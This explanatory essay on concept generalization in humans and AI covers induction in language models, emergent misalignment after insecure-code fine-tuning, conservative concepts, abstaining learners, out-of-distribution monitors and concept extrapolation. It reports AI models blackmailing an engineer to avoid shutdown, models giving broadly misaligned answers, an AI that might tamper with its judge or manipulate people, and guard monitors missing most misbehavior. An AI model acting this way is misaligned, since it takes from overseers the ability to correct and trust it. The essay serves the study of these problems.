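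To explain this, Lepori and colleagues averaged the model's internal representations of the four words, then applied a transformation that stretches some features and shrinks others. For example, it might give more weight to whether a word names a bird and less to its second letter. Using the same transformation for every list, they predicted most of the predictable change in the model's internal state, even for concepts they hadn't used to fit it. A more flexible method that could choose different features for each list did no better.

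A learner of this kind extends a concept to things that resemble an average of its examples, on the features that earlier experience has made important. This could work well for familiar categories such as birds but badly for newly invented ones, where those features may be wrong. Lepori and colleagues tested familiar categories and warn that their results may not apply to invented ones.

### A fact about one invented creature

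People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones are more likely to expect them in sparrows than in whales. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) examined how the same tendency develops in language models. They continued training two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, on the models' usual text mixed with sentences about eight invented entities. The entities and their properties had made-up names, so the models couldn't have read about them before.

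The eight entities formed a family tree, but no sentence mentioned the tree or named a category. The closest relatives shared six properties, entities one branch farther apart shared four, and the most distant shared two. The researchers also gave one entity an extra property that no sentence attributed to its closest relative. Each of the other six entities had an extra property of its own.

They then measured how probable the model considered each extra property for the relative. The "induction advantage" is

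log *p*(property of the closest relative) − average log *p*(property of a more distant entity).

The measure is positive when a fact spreads more within a category than across categories, and zero when the model has no preference. It was positive for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and an OLMo 2 model with a billion. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the two kinds of spread became equal, so the shared properties had produced the difference. After training, the researchers could also reconstruct the whole tree from OLMo 2's internal representations of the eight names.

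Models spread facts along the tree more strongly when they had more ordinary training before being trained on the invented entities. Larger models spread facts less than smaller ones trained on the same data, both among Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and among OLMo 2 models with 1 to 7 billion. The larger Pythia models also memorized the stated facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store each fact separately, while a small one has to save space by grouping entities that share properties.

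This is plausible but not established, because each model also kept the learning rate of its original training run. Sobotka and colleagues held the data fixed, although developers usually give larger models more. With more data, the larger models might have formed the categories too.

A model that spreads a fact less isn't necessarily wrong either. The closest relative appeared with its six shared properties in each of 5,000 training batches, but never with the extra property. If the text were a random sample of true facts, that absence would be evidence that the relative lacked the property. Sobotka and colleagues call spread along the tree "correct", but the text doesn't show whether the relative has the property.

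Once training no longer included the invented sentences, both the memorized facts and their spread along the tree faded within a few hundred steps. A model that had learned one tree learned a conflicting one less well than a model that had learned neither. But after a prompt repeated sentences that grouped the entities differently a few times, models extended a new property according to the prompt's grouping instead of the one learned in training.

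### All bears, bears and some bears

A speaker can also state how far a fact extends. In 2002 Susan Gelman and colleagues found that children from the age of four were most willing to extend a new property to a particular bear if they had heard that "all bears" had it, less willing if they had heard "bears", and least willing if they had heard "some bears". Unlike "all bears", "bears" allows exceptions, but it doesn't indicate how many.

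Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with models that take pictures and text. They first checked whether ten models could recognize the categories and understood "all" and "some". Many wrongly answered "no" when asked whether all the blocks on a table were red. Only two models passed, both from the Qwen3-VL family.

The two models answered questions about 100 categories and properties such as "has the T9 hormone". Their answers followed the same order as the children's, whether the particular bear appeared in a photograph or only in the words "my bear". They extended properties less from plain plurals about objects than from those about animals. The larger model's internal representations of sentences with "every bear" were close to those of sentences with "all bears", so it had learned more than the effect of one word. But two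 related models are a narrow basis for a claim about language models in general, and Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the order of the answers, not their exact strength.

### Red airplanes and broken ones

"Airplanes are fast" should extend to red airplanes but not to airplanes with broken engines. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested 199 such pairs of a category and a feature, including lemons and "yellow" as well as some social stereotypes. They measured how close the feature came to being the model's most probable next word after openings such as "Red airplanes are". A flexible learner should rank the openings in this order:

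1. Airplanes with strong engines are
2. Airplanes are
3. Red airplanes are
4. Airplanes with broken engines are
5. Slow airplanes are

The second and third may be about equal. The smallest Pythia model passed this comparison for 71 percent of the pairs, and two of the larger ones passed it for 96 percent. The test is one-sided, so the higher scores may not reflect better generalization. A model that assigned a much lower probability to red airplanes being fast than to airplanes in general being fast would also pass.

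Larger models did worse at comparing descriptions that mentioned strong engines with descriptions that didn't mention engines. The pass rate fell from 82 percent in the smallest Pythia model to about 50 percent in the largest, which is no better than chance. All the models were also near chance at ranking a red airplane above a broken one.

On the last comparison, between broken airplanes and slow ones, the models passed only 10 to 24 percent of the time. A rate so far below 50 percent can't come from guessing. This may be because the word "slow" makes other words about speed, including "fast", more likely. If so, the measure partly reflects which words go together rather than what the models have learned about airplanes. However, Mun and colleagues checked the measure against texts the models wrote freely, and the two agreed well overall.

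To find out how the training text affects reach, Mun and colleagues trained small models from scratch on children's stories with two invented facts added, "valins are poor" and "pezzdens are fast". In one version, the added text only repeated the facts. This model passed the comparison with irrelevant details 90 percent of the time, but the comparison with strengthening details only 3 percent of the time. In another version, the added text described circumstances that made the feature more or less likely. That model passed the first comparison 35 percent of the time and the second 62 percent.

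A mixture of all the types of text gave the best overall result, 51 percent, compared with 47 percent for repetition alone. The experiment used only two facts and one small architecture, so it can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. It does show that how often a model reads a fact isn't enough to predict how it will extend the fact, since repetition taught the model that pezzdens are fast but not when they would be faster or slower.

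### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far beyond what the training examples cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course.

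The models in both versions learned to produce the same code, so the code alone didn't determine how far the training generalized. Without the explanation, the examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", but the explanation makes the second hypothesis much less plausible. The first hypothesis is narrower, so a learner that followed the size principle would come to prefer it as examples accumulated.

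In some models, more training on a narrow set apparently widens its effects instead. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that the broad change appeared late in fine-tuning, after the models had almost finished learning the narrow task. This doesn't refute the size principle as a rule for a rational learner, because further passes over familiar examples aren't new evidence.

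Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they repeated the training with different random starts, only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently. By contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning. Both could be right if many models can show the effect with some training set but few show it reliably with a given one. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more susceptible, whereas in the experiment on invented entities, larger models spread facts less. These two experiments used different kinds of training and defined spread differently, so neither gives a general law about size.

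Researchers disagree about why the effect is so broad. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that training on harmful examples from four unrelated areas affects the same few directions in the model's internal activity, and that these directions exist before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Strengthening them in a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as high as 45.4 percent. This is good evidence that the directions help cause the behavior, whether or not "persona" is the right word for them.

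*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people, and proposes examining instead how similar the training data are to other inputs in the original model's representations. The two explanations may be compatible, since inputs can be similar by sharing a direction. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helps predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. A question about medicine can therefore resemble insecure code in the features that the model uses, even though their subjects are unrelated.

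In the paper that proposed the persona explanation, broad misalignment increased when a fixed number of bad examples was spread over more subject areas. People likewise extend a new word further when its examples are more varied.

### Good behavior that carries over, and good behavior that doesn't

Developers want some trained behaviors to extend beyond the training examples. In one Anthropic study, some AI models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, later looked for training that would prevent such behavior in situations unlike those in the training data. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of this kind to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow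 also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

Training directly on scenarios like those in the test had a much narrower effect. It suppressed the behavior the test measured, but *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* notes that it didn't reduce misalignment in separate audits. As with the networks that solved visual analogies by a shortcut, success on similar items didn't show which concept the model had learned.

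Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models given the same alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. Since the alignment examples were the same, the difference in how far the models extended them came from the bias each model already had.

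Documents don't always have such an effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. It also didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior, where models scored similarly whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AI.

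### Why does some training reach further?

The best evidence comes from the two comparisons that kept the examples fixed. One used insecure code with and without a harmless purpose, and the other used identical alignment training after different documents. In both, other information about what the examples meant changed how far the model extended them. The advice on ethical dilemmas fits this pattern, since good advice usually includes reasons that apply to many situations. But advice differs from test-like scenarios in many other ways, so the reasons may not explain the difference in results.

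OpenAI's result shows that documents about behavior aren't enough, and that later training can remove their effect. The invented family tree also faded once the text stopped supporting it. Li and colleagues followed their documents with alignment training that the documents helped the model interpret, while OpenAI followed its own with reasoning training. That might explain the different outcomes, but the models, documents and tests also differed.

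Part of the contrast between harmful and helpful training may come from how researchers score them. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's behavior in 28 percent of the situations that its examples left out. If the new behavior is harmful, that is alarmingly far for it to spread, but if it is good, a developer would say that it generalizes poorly because the training failed in the other 72 percent. A fair comparison would train one model on a harmful behavior and a matching good one, and score both on the same untrained situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does part of this by pairing each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

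## Should a learner keep its boundary tight, ask, or extend the concept?

When the doctor in the earlier example had seen four healthy patients, with hormone levels from 38 to 60, a new patient's level of 70 was healthy with a probability of 0.32. The doctor can keep the healthy range tight and treat the patient, extend the range and send the patient home, or order another test. Let needless treatment cost 20 units, a missed illness 100 and the test 5:

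| Policy | Possible error | Probability of error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it tight | Needless treatment | 0.32 | 6.4 |
| Extend | Missed illness | 0.68 | 68 |
| Ask | None, if the test is reliable | 0 | 5 |

The doctor should order the test. With twelve healthy patients, the probability that this patient is healthy is 0.016, so treating the patient has an expected cost of only 0.32, which is less than the price of the test. With four healthy patients and a cost of only 5 for a missed illness, extending the range has the lowest expected cost, at 3.4.

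The best policy depends on a probability, which in turn depends on assumptions about how the patients were chosen. AI safety researchers worry most about cases where a learner has no trustworthy estimate of that probability and one kind of error would be far worse than the others.

### A tight boundary around burritos

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers in AI safety, proposed that such a learner should look for a "conservative concept". This is a simple rule that fits the examples and accepts as little else as possible. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category of numbers, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit:

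| Rule | Members up to 100 | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | simple |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | slightly less simple |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | a bare list |

Yudkowsky wants something like the second or third rule. The first accepts numbers very unlike the examples, and the last can never accept a new one. The size principle also favors small sets, and under strong sampling the four members favor the second rule over the first by about 950 to 1. But the case for conservative concepts depends on wrong acceptances being much worse than wrong rejections, not on strong sampling.

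In Yudkowsky's "burrito problem", an AI sees five burritos and five other things, and must make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other things was a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that fits the examples may ignore poison. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example may teach the AI to avoid that toxin but not ricin or radioactive iodine. The five original burritos contain none of these poisons, so a rule that stays close to them can exclude poisons that nobody thought to mention.

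The rule has to describe the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito may look normal. Yudkowsky also applies the idea to plans. A conservative AI would buy ingredients and cook them instead of assembling a burrito from molecules.

A loose boundary becomes much more dangerous when an AI searches for an extreme item. Suppose a rule is wrong about one in a million of the items it accepts. An AI that picks an accepted item at random will go wrong one time in a million. But if it picks the accepted item that is easiest to make, and the wrong ones are the easiest, it will go wrong every time. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that learns about smiles from smiling faces and then fills all available space with tiny molecular smiley faces, because far more of them fit. Its rule might still be almost perfect on ordinary faces.

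A tight boundary leaves fewer errors for a search to find, but a powerful search needs to find only one. A tight boundary can also exclude valid cases. If all five example burritos contain meat, the AI may refuse to make a vegetarian one.

### Can the learner work out caution by itself?

In a discussion of the proposal, one commenter suggested that a conservative concept is just a classifier with a heavy penalty on false positives, perhaps 100 times the penalty on false negatives. The reply was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. In the number example, "all odd numbers" correctly rejects 4, 14 and 28, so it has no false positives among the examples and incurs no penalty, however large the multiplier. The penalty can't distinguish it from "odd numbers from 3 to 19" until someone labels a number such as 21.

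Paul Christiano (2016), another AI safety researcher, objected that designers can leave this caution to the learner. He considers it hopeless to give an AI examples and hope that it will extend "burrito" as people intended. But he argues that the problem changes if a burrito is defined as whatever a judging process would accept given enough time, and people can run that process. If the judge's verdicts determine the AI's reward, the AI has a reason to avoid doubtful cases. Once it can tell which things are definitely burritos, it can make only those, so nobody has to design a conservative concept.

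Yudkowsky replied that staying close to sample burritos looks much easier than defining an ideal judge, which would have to recognize every poison. The AI might also tamper with the judge or use a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos. If the judge checks one burrito in a hundred, it can spend 50 times as much effort on each check as the AI spent making the burrito, and the total effort of checking will be half that of production. Christiano wasn't certain of this and didn't think that simply asking the judge would be enough.

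Occasional checks are suitable when people can tolerate a few mistakes. If a single bad burrito would be a catastrophe, checking one in a hundred leaves too many unchecked, and the AI has to be cautious before any check has found a bad one.

### Sampling instead of searching

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor proposes that the AI learn a probability distribution *b* over burritos from the examples, then draw a burrito at random from *b* instead of searching for an extreme item. If *b* is accurate, the result should be about as safe as an ordinary burrito.

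The AI may not be able to make every burrito, however. Let *F* be the set of burritos that it can make, and let *p* be the probability that a random draw from *b* is in *F*. If the AI draws only from *F*, each burrito *x* in that set has probability *b*(*x*)/*p*. Now let *c*(*x*) be the harm that *x* would do, which is never negative. The average harm is

Σ *c*(*x*) *b*(*x*)/*p*, over all *x* in *F*.

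Adding the burritos outside *F* to the sum can't make it smaller, so the average harm is at most

(1/*p*) Σ *c*(*x*) *b*(*x*), over all *x*.

The last sum is the average harm of an unrestricted draw. Restricting the choice to a set of probability *p* therefore multiplies any risk by at most 1/*p*. Taylor measures this restriction in "bits of unnaturalness", −log₂ *p*, so each extra bit doubles the limit. If one unrestricted burrito in a million is poisonous, the limits are:

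| Probability of the feasible set | Bits of unnaturalness | Highest possible risk of poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3 | 8 in a million |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | no guarantee |

The worst case occurs when the only burritos the AI can make are the poisonous ones. Then *p* is one in a million, and the AI is certain to make a poisonous one. A designer who checks *p* first can refuse to proceed.

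The bound also holds for any other selection method that makes no burrito more than 1/*p* times as likely as *b* does. This AI chooses its items, like the generator in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, which can produce valid members without identifying the whole set. But Taylor's bound limits the risk from the first item on, if *b* is accurate.

A learner that picked the single most probable burrito to be safe would still end up with an extreme one. Taylor points out in the comments that most of the information in a burrito's exact arrangement of atoms comes from heat, so the most probable burritos under almost any distribution would be small, cold and crystalline.

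### When ordinary burritos look unnatural

Taylor acknowledges that the proposal could paralyze the AI, because any new way of making burritos produces ones that older methods were unlikely to produce. Indirect effects are another problem. Suppose half of all burritos eventually do 1,000 units of good each through a long chain of events, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm each. Making only the harmful half uses just one bit of unnaturalness. This doubles the average harm from 500 to 1,000, which the bound allows, but it also removes all the good.

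The risk of poison adds up across burritos, but ten burritos together could also carry a dangerous message that no single burrito contains. If each has 3 bits of unnaturalness, the ten together can have 30, and the bound on the risk of such a message grows by a factor of about a billion. Taylor suggests also limiting how unnatural the process that selects the burritos can be.

*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) raises a different objection. Suppose a burst of cosmic rays makes all food slightly more radioactive while the AI is collecting examples, so it learns that burritos are radioactive. By the time it has to make one, the radiation has faded. No burrito it can make fits the learned concept, so *p* is zero and the unnaturalness is infinite.

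Someone then gives the AI more options, including burritos full of tiny machines that restore the radioactivity by filtering out ordinary carbon. Some of the examples contained bits of tin foil, so the AI has learned that burritos may contain metal, and the burritos with machines fit the concept, though poorly. The measured unnaturalness falls because the AI can now make these burritos, which nobody would consider natural.

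Taylor answered that burritos full of machines would still be very unnatural, since ordinary burritos don't contain any. Armstrong agreed but pointed out that *b* rules out ordinary burritos and not the ones full of machines. Armstrong also conceded that another example might have been better.

Taylor's bound still works despite this objection. If the machines reduce the unnaturalness from infinity to 100 bits, a designer who allows at most 10 will still stop the AI. But the AI then makes no burritos at all, even though ordinary ones would be safe. Adding options can only raise *p*, so a falling score doesn't mean the new options are good. This case also shows that staying close to the known examples preserves their accidental features along with the important ones.

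### Asking only when the candidates disagree

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to reject everything unfamiliar. In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, a framework from 2008, the learner receives items one at a time and must either label each one or answer "don't know". *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the two main conditions: every label must be correct, and the number of "don't know" answers must stay below a limit that grows only moderately with the difficulty of the problem.

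If the list of hypotheses is finite, the learner can simply track its version space and answer only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it says "don't know" and learns the true label, which rules out at least one hypothesis. With *N* hypotheses, it can therefore say "don't know" at most *N* − 1 times, a limit that *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) also reports. For example, if the largest Dax has size 5, 6, 7 or 8, the learner says "don't know" at most three times.

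The guarantee can require many examples. Suppose items have *n* yes-or-no features and exactly one combination of features belongs to the category. The learner may have to see 2ⁿ − 1 items before it is sure which one, and with 20 features that is more than a million. A learner that answered "not a member" until it met the one member would make only one mistake. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) explains that KWIK gives a mistake an infinite penalty and a "don't know" a finite one. Relaxed versions allow a fixed number of mistakes.

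The guarantee of no mistakes also holds only if the true category is on the list. After seeing Daxes of sizes 2, 3 and 5, a learner that considers only unbroken ranges will call an object of size 4 a Dax without asking, even if the true rule is "prime numbers". *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) extends the framework to categories outside the list. It also lets a learner abstain indefinitely, whereas abstention in KWIK is meant to be temporary.

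### A classifier that can answer "unknown"

Most classifiers don't maintain a list of hypotheses, and a neural network may give a confident label to an item far from its data. One remedy is to add the answer "unknown". But nobody can collect representative examples of everything unknown. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, therefore proposed penalizing a classifier for the space it claims. If *V* is the share of all possible inputs that it assigns to known categories, training would minimize

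errors on the examples + λ × complexity + μ × *g*(*V*),

where λ and μ set the strength of the penalties and *g* turns the share into a number large enough to matter. Suppose possible sizes run from 1 to 100. "Every size" claims all of that space, sizes 1 to 10 claim 9 percent, and sizes 2 to 5 claim 3 percent. The volume penalty favors the last. The complexity penalty keeps the classifier from drawing a separate tiny interval around each known Dax. If more Daxes turn up outside the boundary, the cost of misclassifying them eventually forces it to expand.

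*V* is easy to measure for a classifier built from simple yes-or-no questions, but an image classifier has far too many possible inputs to check one by one. Turner suggested using a network to compress images into fewer features and then searching for the boundary there. This works only if the compression doesn't give unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones. Volume also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, sizes 2 to 5 take up 20 percent of the space instead of 3 percent. Turner hadn't tested the proposal.

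### How well do detectors recognize unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers have tested many methods that add a warning for unfamiliar inputs to an existing classifier. Some measure how uncertain the classifier's answer is, and others measure how far an input is from the training data in the network's features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither approach measures whether the input belongs to a new category. A photograph of a known category can be hard to label because it is blurry, and an airplane may look clearly like a cat in the few features that a network uses to separate cats from dogs.

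In one demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector based on distance could recognize dogs as unfamiliar. The probability that it ranked a random dog picture as stranger than a random familiar picture was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Training had never required the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs. In larger networks, picking the most useful features raised this probability by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those features required unfamiliar pictures, and the best features for one kind of unfamiliar picture could be worse for another.

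Tests are especially hard when the unfamiliar categories closely resemble the familiar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 ImageNet pictures that had one of the dataset's thousand labels but belonged to none of those categories. One showed a fish called a Denison barb, labeled as an electric ray. With each detector set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures, every combination of classifier and detector also accepted at least 51 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Combinations whose classifier was trained on ImageNet's labels accepted at least 64.4 percent.

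At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 pictures were unfamiliar, the system would ask about 36 of them and silently mislabel the other 64. It would also ask about 495 familiar pictures. These numbers are close to a worst case, because human labelers had already confused the unfamiliar pictures in the test with known categories. Rozumnyi and colleagues found their collection 3.8 times as hard as an earlier one for the best supervised methods.

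The difficulty extends beyond mislabeled photographs. On one task in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images, the detector with the best average results accepted 93.4 percent of rye flakes as familiar. A faulty test can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a score of 0.326, worse than guessing, which occurred because the supposedly unfamiliar category was in the training data. After the researchers removed that category and retrained, the score rose to 0.911. They looked for signs of this mistake in 24 standard pairs of data sets and concluded that the usual way of building tests doesn't cause it, so it probably doesn't explain the poor results in general.

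For language models, a warning about unfamiliar inputs can supplement a guard model, which checks for misaligned behavior. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a guard model caught 38.8 percent of misaligned behavior while flagging 1 percent of harmless cases. Adding two measures of unfamiliarity raised the share caught to 44.8 percent, which still left more than half undetected.

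### When a concept splinters

Rejecting or asking about every unfamiliar item would make an AI nearly useless in a changing world, so Stuart Armstrong studies how an AI could extend its concepts. "Model splintering" occurs when the features behind a concept or goal stop occurring together as the AI's model of the world changes. "Concept extrapolation" means extending the concept across that change. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong places these changes on a continuum, from a car in a new color to a revolution in physics. A concept may have one obvious successor or several. "Temperature", for example, could mean either a physical quantity or how hot something feels.

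Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each red cube and 0 for each blue egg, and has seen nothing else. For any number α from 0 to 1, the goal

*R* = α × (1 if red) + (1 − α) × (1 if a cube)

gives the correct score for every object so far. A red egg, however, scores α. If α is 1 the robot wants red things, and if α is 0 it wants cubes. In Armstrong's terms the goal has splintered, because natural ways of extending it now disagree. The robot should then become more cautious or ask for help.

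The word "natural" matters in this definition because some contrived extension always disagrees, as with Goodman's emeralds. Armstrong relies on an inductive bias toward simplicity to exclude such extensions.

### One question about the whole concept

Armstrong's method is to find several extensions that fit the labeled examples but differ on new, unlabeled ones, then choose among them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) had already introduced a two-stage method of this kind, which uses a few labels to make the choice. One answer can be more useful here than in ordinary labeling, because it may settle a whole class of items. If a person says a red egg doesn't count, the robot can also reject red pyramids.

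Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, built a test from pictures of faces. In the labeled pictures, smiling faces had the word "happy" written on them and the others had "sad". In the unlabeled pictures, some smiling faces had "sad" written on them and some unsmiling ones had "happy". The algorithm had to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. When a tenth of the unlabeled pictures were mismatched, the company's method scored 92.5 percent, while a mostly random method can reach 75 percent.

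The learner relies much on the unlabeled pictures because, as Armstrong explains in an interview with AXRP, they show which features can occur without each other. In principle, an algorithm could sort all the pictures into four groups and then try both ways of labeling the mismatched ones. The test therefore shows that a learner can find alternatives after it has seen the new cases, but not that it can do so beforehand.

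Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the approach to a video game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. Their algorithm recorded the start of 50 new levels without any rewards and produced two candidate goals. A person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin. After a little more training toward that goal, they tested the agent on 50,000 levels:

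| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random heights | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal that the person chose | 71.7% |

The extra training was 0.05 percent as long as the original, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The agent also turned back for coins that the standard agent ran past, but it still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues kept the algorithm proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

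More varied training can solve the same problem without the learner having to ask anyone. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced this test, found that agents ignored the coin less often when it was placed randomly in more of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to pursue them throughout the level. This is a simple fix if designers know that the coin's position matters, while Armstrong's method is meant for cases in which they don't.

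### Does a right extension exist?

The person in the coin experiment knew the intended goal, but people haven't decided how to apply many concepts to new cases. Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that extending human values must succeed or that it must fail. As an example of success, Armstrong mentions the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the original writers didn't intend.

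When several extensions seem acceptable, Armstrong suggests compromising, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores so that none is neglected. Suppose one extension of "a good society" measures liberty and another measures freedom from pain. A society that scores 10 on both gets ln 10 + ln 10, or 4.6, while one that scores 19 and 1 gets 2.9.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that this compromise fails when two extensions are opposites. A person who has always wanted a high bank balance might want it high forever, or might want it high only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Beyond that length, no balance is good by both standards. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behavior points to it, and he described the compromise as a placeholder. The reply is sensible, but it again relies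 on a judgment about which new features matter.

Miles (2022) makes this dependence the main claim in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, arguing that an AI needs human values to learn human concepts in a form it can extend. Armstrong makes a related argument in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (August 2026), that an AI with unlimited observation and computing power could work out the facts, but extending values would still involve moral choices that observation doesn't settle.

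Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, agrees that there may be no objectively correct extension. For instance, whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may depend on a particularly human way of extending moral concepts. But Carlsmith thinks this is often less dangerous than it sounds. A concept only has to withstand as much optimization as an AI applies to it, and an AI that tries to be honest optimizes for "honesty" less than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Borderline cases may also matter less, and an AI can often ask about them.

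Carlsmith considers manipulation an important exception. An advanced AI may find ways of influencing people that no existing example covers and that people can't understand. If it draws the boundary of "manipulation" too narrowly, it could do serious harm while following its own concept. Asking people is also less reliable, because the AI may already have influenced their answers.
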